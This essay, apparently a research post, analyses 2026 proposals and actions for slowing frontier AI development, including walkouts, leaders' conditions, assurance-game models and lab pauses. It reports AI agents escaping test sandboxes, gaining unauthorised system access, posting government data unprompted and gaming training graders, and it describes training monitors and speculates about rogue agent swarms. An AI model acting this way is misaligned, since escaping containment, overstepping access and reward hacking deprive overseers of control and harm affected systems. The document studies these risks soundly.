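Some people stay for the money, especially those whose shares haven't vested. That reason weakens as employees sell shares, which is easier now that Anthropic is listed on the stock market. Supporters could replace some of the lost pay for people who want to leave but can't afford to, though a compensated resignation would be less convincing as a sacrifice.

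Visas are a harder constraint. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* cites an estimate that about two thirds of top AI researchers in the US were educated abroad. Some have since become citizens or permanent residents, but those on H-1B work visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. Citizens could take the lead, but that would leave out many of the researchers a lab would miss most.

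Some people also stay because they think their own work is harmless or that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. They aren't staying for fear of losing pay or a visa, and a guarantee that others would leave too wouldn't persuade them to go.

### The conditional walkout

The pledge proposed in May 2026 is designed for researchers who would stop work if enough others did. Each would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months, but only once at least N employees at every frontier lab had made the same promise. The proposal leaves both numbers open. Signers could take unpaid leave, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research. A website would check where each person works and publish a running total for each lab under a code letter. It would keep the signers' names secret until every lab reached N, then make them public.

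This removes the fear of stopping alone, but it lets the least willing lab block the walkout. Suppose N is 50 and seven labs count. If six of them have 200 signatories each and the seventh has 49, none of the 1,249 signatories walks out.

The seven labs named in the proposal include xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. *Pacing the Frontier* asked far less of its signatories than the proposal does, and on its first day only 18 of them came from outside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. So xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would each have fallen short of even an N of 20, although their employees may never have seen the statement. Researchers in China might also attract government scrutiny by joining. Leaving out the Chinese labs would make the trigger easier to reach, but some American researchers might then refuse to sign.

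If N is small, the walkout might happen but barely slow a lab with thousands of employees, while a large N might never be reached. If K is two months, a lab could plan around the walkout, but few people can go without pay for twelve. One commenter on the proposal used a capability index to estimate that xAI and other labs the commenter considered untrustworthy were two to five months behind the leader. If so, a year-long walkout at only the leading labs would delay dangerous capabilities by a few months at most.

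Secrecy is a practical problem, because the proposal gives no risk-free way to confirm that someone works at a lab. Signers may also be insincere. A pledge requires nothing of them until its trigger occurs, so some people might sign because they expect it never to occur, and keep working if it does. OpenAI's staff faced none of these obstacles when they threatened to leave in 2023. They all worked for one company, they could see each other's names, and another employer had promised to hire them.

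The author thinks the labs still need their researchers, but agrees that a walkout may not be able to have a major effect for much longer. AI agents, which would not join a walkout, already do much of the work at OpenAI.

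## What lab leaders say would make them slow down

Leaders of frontier labs have said for years that they would slow down under certain conditions, usually one of five: rivals slow too, the US keeps its lead over China, governments set or permit common rules, someone can check who is slowing, or the danger proves real. On 12 September 2026 the heads of several labs went further and endorsed a slower pace outright. But hardly any of their conditions come with a number or a date, and most depend on what others do. Outside checking is the main one a lab can act on alone, because it can let inspectors in without anyone's permission, and two labs promised to do so.

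### Nine hours on a Saturday

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time, four days after Coxon's resignation. Berkowitz (2026) describes the responses in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. At 11 a.m. Elon Musk quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details "need working through".

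Musk's reply was the most surprising, since xAI had been absent from the July staff statement. But he signed the 2023 pause letter and launched xAI within months, so his three-word agreement is weak evidence of what he will do.

Altman offered more. He promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic in giving independent evaluators employee-like access. In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The delay is a real sacrifice, but a limited one for a company that can raise money privately. By the end of the month, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

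None of the four announced a slower training schedule that day. Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement, but the only step Anthropic took alone was to let evaluators in. He left limits on speed to a second step, which needs the whole industry, and a third, which needs other countries. Altman later said progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Outsiders can't check that without knowing how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone.

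Critics suspected the labs of self-interest. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their call was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. He added in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's listing. Thompson (2026) allowed in *Frontier Overhangs* that the labs might be sincere, but thought extra time would also help them strategically.

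A wish to keep the companies' current rankings would explain Amodei's position better than Musk's or Altman's, because a company that is behind has little to gain from a freeze. All four leaders had a reason to act before Congress did, since members were demanding action 51 days before an election, but their fear could also be real. Their motives matter less than whether they would have to slow down once someone met their conditions.

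### Waiting for rivals

OpenAI made the oldest promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. The company was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

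This is a more radical promise than a joint slowdown, because OpenAI would give up the race and help a rival win it. It also includes a numerical threshold, but OpenAI decides whether the rival shares its values and whether the rival is ahead. By September 2026, OpenAI's leaders were talking openly about the arrival of AGI, according to Axios. Altman had just endorsed the safety plan of a competitor that Karpf considered the front-runner, but OpenAI kept competing with that company.

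Later leaders have mostly said that others would need to slow down too. In 2023 a reporter asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to pause. "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" he replied (Fortune, 2023). In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis and Amodei both said that a slower pace would probably be better (Transformer, *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*). Hassabis added that it would take coordination. When an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too, he said he thought so.

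On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, and it made its conditional promise to slow at the same time. It saw little use in pausing alone, saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it wanted. Commentators quoted that line back at Amodei in September.

These leaders cannot force rivals to slow down, but each could make an offer precise enough for a rival to accept. Their statements are far too vague for that. "Others" doesn't identify any companies, and even Anthropic's promise, which refers to developers "at or near the frontier", leaves open which companies count and how much slowing is enough. Halden, the hypothetical lab, could for example announce that it will postpone its next training run by three months if four named competitors promise the same by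 1 March and let evaluators confirm it. Each competitor would then have to accept or refuse in public.

In his September essay, Jakub Pachocki wrote that he expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns "to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". On his account, labs should slow down before common standards exist rather than wait for them, which reverses the usual order. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, read this as a sign that industry leaders are beginning to agree. But Pachocki was stating a hope about labs in general, and did not say when OpenAI would slow or by how much.

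### Staying ahead of China

In January, Semafor reported, Amodei argued that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He was more specific in September, writing that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, and that if American companies slow by more than that lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

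Taken literally, this limits how much the labs could slow down but sets no condition for starting. If the lead is six months, American labs could together slow by up to six months without any concession from China. So competition with China is a poor reason to refuse a short joint delay. A better reason is that the labs can use up their lead only once and might want to save it for more dangerous models.

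Lifland thinks the ceiling is far too low, because making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown and the American lead is nowhere near that long. He favours an early pause, partly to show China that the US is serious. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

The lead is also hard to measure. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country has to lead on, by how much and for how long. If American models were nine months ahead at programming and three months ahead at controlling robots, it would be unclear under Amodei's rule whether the labs could slow by nine months or by three. Companies have some control over the lead, since they can guard their models against theft, but governments decide who may buy advanced chips. Amodei said at Davos that if the US stopped selling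 such chips to China, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work that out.

A slowdown that preserves the American lead is unattractive to the country that is behind. The Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (roughly, "We mustn't let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us"; Huxiu, 2026) argues that for a follower, slowing down means never catching up. It describes international coordination and mandatory standards as ways to write the current industrial ranking into law. One commentary isn't Chinese policy, but any Chinese negotiator could make the same objection, and Amodei's condition gives them grounds for it.

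Amodei ranks possible AI agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Getting both sides to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which would slow AI the most, would be harder still. He compares a deal on AI to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. Two countries under the same cap can end up equal, whereas two countries under the same speed limit stay as far apart as they started.

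### Waiting for government, and letting inspectors in

Pichai said in 2023 that he saw no effective way to pause without governments, and Amodei wants their help with competition law. Altman, however, said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. A company can indeed use evaluators or delay its own work without either. A pact among rivals to limit how fast they improve their products is much riskier legally, so companies have a better excuse to wait for government before making such a pact than before taking other steps.

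Companies also lobby, which influences whether governments act. OpenAI says it is pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, but Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company may reasonably prefer one federal rule to differing state rules, but its leader is still partly responsible for the delay if he says he is waiting for rules while his lobbyists oppose them.

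The Trump administration has shown little interest in slowing AI development. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause." Three weeks later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu says the accord is deliberately light and leaves the companies to police themselves under "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Sacks took it to mean that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start".

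Lab leaders asked for common rules, and the accord gave them a set that all the main American labs accepted, but no term that Basu reports limits anyone's speed. Leaders who make common rules a condition for slowing therefore need to say which rules they mean. Hassabis has proposed an industry-funded standards body that would test models for national security risks, modelled on the organisation through which American brokerages regulate themselves. Musk suggested giving competitors a week or two to examine each new model. His proposal is unusually specific, but it would delay each release by at most two weeks and need not delay training.

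Verification is the condition that labs have done the most to meet. Amodei's evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether a lab follows its stated practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess how well its models and training methods are aligned. Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with them. Each lab can decide for itself whether to admit evaluators, and anyone can see whether it has done so.

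Evaluators can only check specific commitments, though, and Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows what pacing means in practice or how anyone would enforce it. An evaluator inside Halden could confirm that it had run a promised test, or that it had started no training run above an agreed size before 1 March, but not that it was "pacing" if Halden had never defined the word.

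### Waiting for proof of danger

Some leaders say they would slow or stop if the danger were clear enough. In November Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is the strongest promise any of them has made. It depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, not on rivals, China or Congress, but he names no result that would change their minds.

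OpenAI was just as vague in 2023. It suggested independent review "at some point" and said the most advanced developers might also need to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. Pachocki was more urgent in 2026, implying a deadline without giving a date. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

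Evidence of danger has affected what leaders say. Amodei gives the Hugging Face breach as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He responded by proposing pacing, but he still rejected a pause.

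It would help to know in advance what evidence would justify more than that. Halden could say that it will stop training larger models if one of its agents copies itself outside the company and keeps running there for a week, or if evaluators find a model hiding its abilities in a safety test. Thresholds written down beforehand are harder to change after an incident, when the company has an incentive to decide that the incident didn't count. Leaders might still set them too high.

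### Zuckerberg, Huang and Nadella

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that every lab has the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models at a safe pace, and can do so on its own. He added that AI companies already face "significant liability" if they cause harm. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also thought each company should pace itself until it is confident in its product. He said no new laws are needed because "the market forces are already there."

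Zuckerberg is right that labs can delay their own training, as OpenAI did after the breach. His point about liability is reasonable when a company can pay for the harm and a court can trace the harm to that company. It fails for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth or leaves nobody to sue, which is the kind of risk that worries his critics most. Quite a few people at Meta seem to disagree with him, including Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of its AI division, who signed the July statement.

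Huang's argument doesn't cover harm that occurs before a product is released. Customers can punish a company for a bad product only once they have it, but the models that attacked Hugging Face escaped during internal tests, before any customer had bought them. Huang also sells the chips that a slowdown would leave idle, though a financial interest doesn't make him or Amodei wrong.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing" to get alignment right and liked the idea of embedded evaluators. But he said that a handful of entities must not control the process, and that it needed broad representation across countries and fields, including academia. Broad representation would answer Karpf's worry about an industry supervising itself. It would also make agreement slower, because more people would have to consent. Nadella didn't say how many would be enough.

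### When trust is enough

A simple game shows why it matters whether leaders mean what they say about rivals. Two labs each choose to slow or race without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers below show how good each result is for the lab making the choice.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows | 4 | 0 |
| Lab races | 3 | 2 |

Both labs do best if both slow, but each is afraid of slowing alone. Suppose a lab that slows gets 4 if its rival also slows and 0 if the rival races, while a lab that races gets 3 if its rival slows and 2 if the rival also races. If the rival slows with probability *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Slowing is therefore better when *p* is above 2/3. A lab that puts the chance at 60% expects 2.4 from slowing and 2.6 from racing, so it races. At 75%, it expects 3 from slowing and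 2.75 from racing, so it slows.

This is an assurance game, and having more rivals makes it harder for labs to slow together. If a lab has four rivals who decide independently, and it gets the payoff of 4 only when all of them slow, then slowing makes sense only if it is about 90% sure that each one will. A refusal like Zuckerberg's can therefore keep labs racing even if they are willing to slow, provided they think Meta is close enough to overtake them.

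If racing while the rival slows is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner takes most of the market, then racing is worth 3*p* + 2. That is more than the 4*p* from slowing for every value of *p*. Even a lab that is certain its rival will slow does better by racing, 5 against 4. Trusting the rival no longer gives a lab a reason to slow, and the labs are in a true prisoner's dilemma.

Enforcement can lead labs to slow down. Suppose a regulator catches half of the labs that race and gives each a fine worth 3. The average fine for racing is then 1.5, and a lab slows if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to slow. If the average fine is above 2, the lab slows whatever its rival does.

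Embedded evaluators can also achieve more in the first game than in the second. In the first, an evaluator who confirms that a rival has slowed raises *p*, which may be enough. In the second, the same report changes nothing unless a penalty follows. Karpf makes this objection to Amodei's comparison of evaluators to bank supervisors, who matter because the government can punish the bank.

What most of the leaders who support pacing say they want matches the first game. Hassabis would support a pause if everyone paused, and Anthropic expects to slow if its rivals verifiably do. According to Axios, Altman said in July that pacing was "in everyone's interest". The usual complaint that slowing alone would put a lab at too great a disadvantage fits both games, since a lab that slows alone gets 0 in each.

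Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". That fear makes cooperation much harder in the first game, but it doesn't turn it into the second. If slowing while the other country races is worth −10 instead of 0, a country has to be more than 92% sure that the other will slow before slowing is the better choice, and few governments are ever that sure of a rival without inspections.

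However, a leader in the second game would say the same thing. A lab in either game gains when its rival slows, so it has a reason to call for slowing whether or not it would slow too. Only a lab's behaviour can show which game it is in, especially what it does once its rivals have verifiably slowed.

### The case for safer hands

Many people who fear AI build it anyway because they think somebody worse would build it otherwise. They believe that someone will build powerful AI whatever a careful lab does, and that the result will be better if the careful lab gets there first or at least helps set the industry's standards. They also believe that the lab's presence doesn't speed up everyone else enough to cancel the benefit.

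The last part is easy to underestimate. Suppose that if Halden stays out of the race, a careless lab is certain to build powerful AI first, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If Halden joins, it has an even chance of winning, and the risk if it wins is 10%. The overall risk falls to 15%, so Halden is right to join. But suppose the extra competition makes both labs hurry and raises each one's risk by half, to 15% for Halden and 30% for the careless lab. The overall risk is then 22.5%, and Halden has made things worse by joining. With these numbers, joining does harm if haste raises both labs' risks by more than a third.

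Amodei writes that his "Race to the Top" means showing that careful practices are possible and making competitors copy them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon take more interest in it. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators within hours is good evidence that this can work. Amodei also admits that leading speeds up the whole field, even though it gives Anthropic more influence.

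He still uses the older version when he writes about China, saying "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." Who owns the AI matters a great deal if the main danger is that the owner will misuse it, for example to repress people, but matters less if the main danger is that nobody can control it, because a well-meaning owner would lose control too. Since even Pachocki and Hubinger admit that their companies haven't solved alignment, a careful lab may be only slightly less likely than a careless one to lose control of its AI.

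Pachocki, quoted by Willison (2026), says the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI. Defenders do need capable tools to secure infrastructure and to stop rogue agents as they act. But a defensive system must itself be trustworthy, and Pachocki doubts that labs can yet monitor their models well enough. The Huxiu commentary objects more sharply that someone who argues both that he must be fastest and that everyone should slow down can achieve only the first.

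The argument is also weaker when several labs use it at once. The founders of OpenAI and of Anthropic each thought they would handle AI more responsibly than the company ahead of them, and they can't both have been the safest choice. The belief also changes the payoffs. A lab that thinks the world is better off if it wins alone may assign a payoff of 5 to racing past a slower rival, where a less confident lab would assign 3. It would then keep racing out of concern for safety, even after its rival had verifiably slowed.

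The world gains little from a safer lab being first unless that lab is willing to give up some of its lead. If Halden stays six months ahead, for example, it would need to use some of that time to test its models for longer. Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and in November it delayed its next model.

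## Whether companies have slowed, and by how much

Frontier labs slowed some of their work in 2026. OpenAI paused training twice in three months after its AI agents misbehaved. Anthropic suspended part of its training in the summer, and in November it disclosed that it had postponed its next model by at least six weeks. But both labs continued other research, and the slowdowns probably gained little time. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

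### The promises in safety frameworks

Labs publish safety frameworks that describe what they will do if their models become dangerously capable. These promises are a useful test of conduct because a company makes them before it knows what it will have to give up to keep them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). To explain the change, it cited what would happen if one developer paused for safety and the others didn't. Four months later, it promised to slow if rivals verifiably did the same.

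The argument may be sound, and openly dropping a promise is better than quietly breaking it. But Anthropic dropped this one while training Mythos Preview, a model it came to regard as a likely target for well-resourced attackers. A commitment to pause does little to restrain a company that can withdraw it just as it starts building the models the commitment covers.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached this threshold. By 1 September the company was sure it had, making Astra the first model OpenAI had rated Critical.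 In expert-led tests described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the host computer.

OpenAI acted on its threshold by delaying parts of Astra's development and release, tightening security and adding monitoring. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. On 3 September, two days after announcing the Critical rating, OpenAI released Astra, but at first limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. In practice, the rating meant that OpenAI had to add safeguards before continuing, and OpenAI itself judged when it had added enough.

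The safeguards may well have been better by then. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But the test compared two different models, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the delay.

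### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause, after the breach in July, had several parts that ended at different times. The company first stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, but held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said on 18 August that this run was still on hold, and the company restarted it ten days later. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller-scale training and evaluations had continued in the meantime.

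OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no total. Its new automated monitoring continues after the pause. The monitors check the models' activity during training and can call in staff, who are expected to stop a run if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. A permanent overhead of that size could eventually slow the company more than a two-week pause, unless OpenAI buys more chips.

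The second pause came on 25 September, when OpenAI suspended training of its latest models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Condon, 2026). Hours earlier that day, the company had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching US government websites over the summer. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

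That condition includes no date and no test that an outsider could apply, so the statement alone can't show how much time OpenAI lost to the second pause. Both pauses followed embarrassing incidents. They are good evidence that OpenAI will stop some training when its agents cause trouble in public, but they don't show whether it would stop over a warning sign that only its own staff had seen.

OpenAI's decision not to list its shares in 2026 does not change its training schedule. It may make a future pause easier, since the company won't have to explain a missed launch to public shareholders.

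### What Anthropic had already paused

OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some of their work, but "neither is stopping," according to Mills and Sabin's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's insistence, a few days earlier, that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its work too.

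Anthropic's pause followed three incidents, reported on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. The company also suspended the riskier reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with a grader that rewards success) for several weeks. Most training in these environments had resumed by the end of August.

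Anthropic had also interrupted its work earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to get high scores from its grader without doing the task properly. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. Mills and Sabin list this transfer among Anthropic's responses to the incidents, but it began in April, and most of the teams had finished the work by early summer.

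A lab has commercial reasons to fix some broken training tasks, since they waste computing power and teach a model bad habits that customers will notice. Even so, the repairs probably made the models safer. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible, then put it in simulations resembling the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while several of Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe.

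Anthropic defines pacing within a company as a series of decisions that put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. All these episodes fit that definition, but none necessarily delayed a launch. Anthropic had released another model, Fable 5.1, by the time the newsletter post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* discussed the summer pauses.

### The steps of 30 November

Amodei's second pacing essay described a broader set of measures, which Anthropic had taken or promised without waiting for a law or for its rivals.

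| Step | What it leaves running |
|---|---|
| Start pretraining the next model in January instead of November, or later if safety progress is too slow | Other research and development |
| Pause general release of new frontier models until the filters against misuse improve | Models already on sale, and Anthropic's own use of unreleased ones |
| Limit staff use of one frontier model during further testing | Limited use of that model, and full use of older ones |
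| Wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve later models | The same research with older models |
| Give outside evaluators employee-like access | All training and research |

Some coverage conflated the first two steps. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei applies the six weeks to pretraining, and the pause in general release has no fixed length. The difference matters because delaying a release does little to slow research.

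Anthropic also moved a "significant number of researchers" from capabilities to safety, according to RogerDearnaley, who listed this among the company's costly actions in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. The move could slow Anthropic for longer than a postponed run would, as long as neither new hires nor AI agents take over the researchers' old work.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the pretraining delay. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of conviction than either of OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic did not have a recent accident to account for.

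### Letting outsiders watch

METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture have evaluators inside Anthropic, according to CyberScoop. The evaluators don't directly slow any training, and the duties Amodei described in September don't include stopping a run. Anthropic gives up secrecy and some control over what the public learns about it.

Anthropic invited METR's researchers to review internal data and interview staff. The researchers estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This was an awkward result for a company that had publicly called for slower progress. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and investors may have found the estimate attractive, so its publication is a poor test of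 how much embarrassment Anthropic would tolerate. A better test would be whether a finding that a model about to go on sale was unsafe would be published.

Evaluators could also check the slowdowns themselves, including what Anthropic's chips did while the pretraining run was on hold.

### Six weeks, or two to three days?

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both can be right, because Amodei is measuring how much of its lead Anthropic might lose, while Lifland is measuring how much longer the world has to prepare.

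The estimate is so low because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research and development. Suppose a lab called Halden similarly postpones a training run by six weeks, from November to January. Its researchers use the time to test better training methods, so the run is more efficient than it would have been in November. Halden gets its model later, but the model is better, which makes up for much of the delay.

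The 14-day wait could achieve more, despite being much shorter than six weeks. If it applied throughout the period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the length Amodei wants in law, the estimated delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

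A waiting period has this effect because it slows the feedback loop and applies again to each new model. Each wait causes a longer delay as AI does more of the research. Suppose Halden finishes a model that lets its researchers work 1.5 times as fast as they could with the previous one. During a 14-day wait, they use the old model to do work that would have taken a little over nine days with the new one, so the wait delays Halden by just under five days. If the new model would have tripled their speed, the same wait delays Halden by more than nine days.

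These figures describe different kinds of decisions, so ranking them would be misleading. Anthropic has already taken the six weeks, whereas the larger estimates assume that a rule stays in force through months or years of rapid progress. Anthropic calls its wait an experiment and could drop it. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also generously assume that it covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's wait covers only models that advance the frontier, and the company decides which ones those are. If Anthropic waits alone, a rival close behind it may reach the same capabilities on schedule.

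The modelling is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project simulates many possible paths of AI progress and reports the median, but the results vary widely. In November, METR's findings about Anthropic surprised the AI Futures Project by implying that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the project's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They could not firmly explain the miss. Postponing one run by six weeks might delay dangerous capabilities by ten days rather than two, but the model would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the delay to be six weeks.

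An estimate of how long the postponement itself delays AI also leaves out the benefits of what Anthropic does with the time. The company says it will use the six weeks mainly to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve alignment. Better security could hold a rival back by months if it stops the rival from stealing the next model.

### Slower than a much faster pace

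Judging by METR's estimate, these delays are small compared with the underlying trend. The evaluators' central estimate was that progress had doubled in speed, though they would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic were progressing at twice its earlier rate and stopped completely for six weeks, which is far more than it has done, it would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92.

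Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can fully replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody slows down substantially. They became more alarmed in the same months that the labs announced their pauses.

Commercial pressure had grown as well. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the largest initial public offering on record. Within days the shares had dipped below their $83 offering price, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. A newly public company with a falling share price has an obvious reason not to announce a delay to its next product.

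Amodei announced the delay anyway, and the shares rose 15.9% that day to $106.45. Investors may have thought it would make Anthropic's models safer to buy, or that it was too short to matter, or they may have been reacting to something else. One day's trading can't distinguish between these explanations. But the rise is evidence against the idea that slowing always lowers a lab's share price, at least when the delay is six weeks and the company is still selling its existing models.

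*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that a week after Astra's release, demand was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. That same week, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals. A shortage of computing power gives a lab a reason to postpone training and use its chips to serve customers, but the revenue from those customers pays for larger training runs later.

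Neither company plans to stop. On the day Amodei published his essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". But they also proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people.

### Is it safety-washing?

In September, David Sacks challenged labs that really wanted to slow down to do so without waiting for government. The challenge was fair, and Anthropic has partly met it. It delayed its own pretraining although no law required it to and no rival had publicly promised to do the same. It also said it would try out a waiting period without waiting for Congress to impose one. But its own wait is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period it wants the law to require. The gap could mean that Anthropic would accept a stricter rule if its competitors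 had to follow it too, or that it wants credit for a rule that barely affects it.

Archimedes, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing", meaning ordinary business presented as caution. Anthropic could have just finished pretraining one group of models and been about to use its time and chips for their later training anyway, which would make the six weeks a normal gap between runs. Another reader was uneasy that the delay would end at about the time the new Congress took its seats.

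Jacob Young replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that somebody inside Anthropic would expose it if it were false. This is plausible for an outright lie, since many people there must know what the company's computers are doing. But if the delay was real and Anthropic gave up little by it, insiders would have nothing to expose. Afterimage, another commenter on the post, argued that faking a pause now would sacrifice the company's reputation for a very small gain. That is a good reason to think the postponement happened, but it is little evidence of how much Anthropic gave up.

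Mowshowitz makes a broader criticism that applies even if Anthropic is acting in good faith. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing against its own interests. He objects that it is racing to superintelligence to set an example of safety, which encourages other labs to race too and to copy its example. If that example is inadequate, as he believes, a few weeks' delay doesn't make up for the extra speed.

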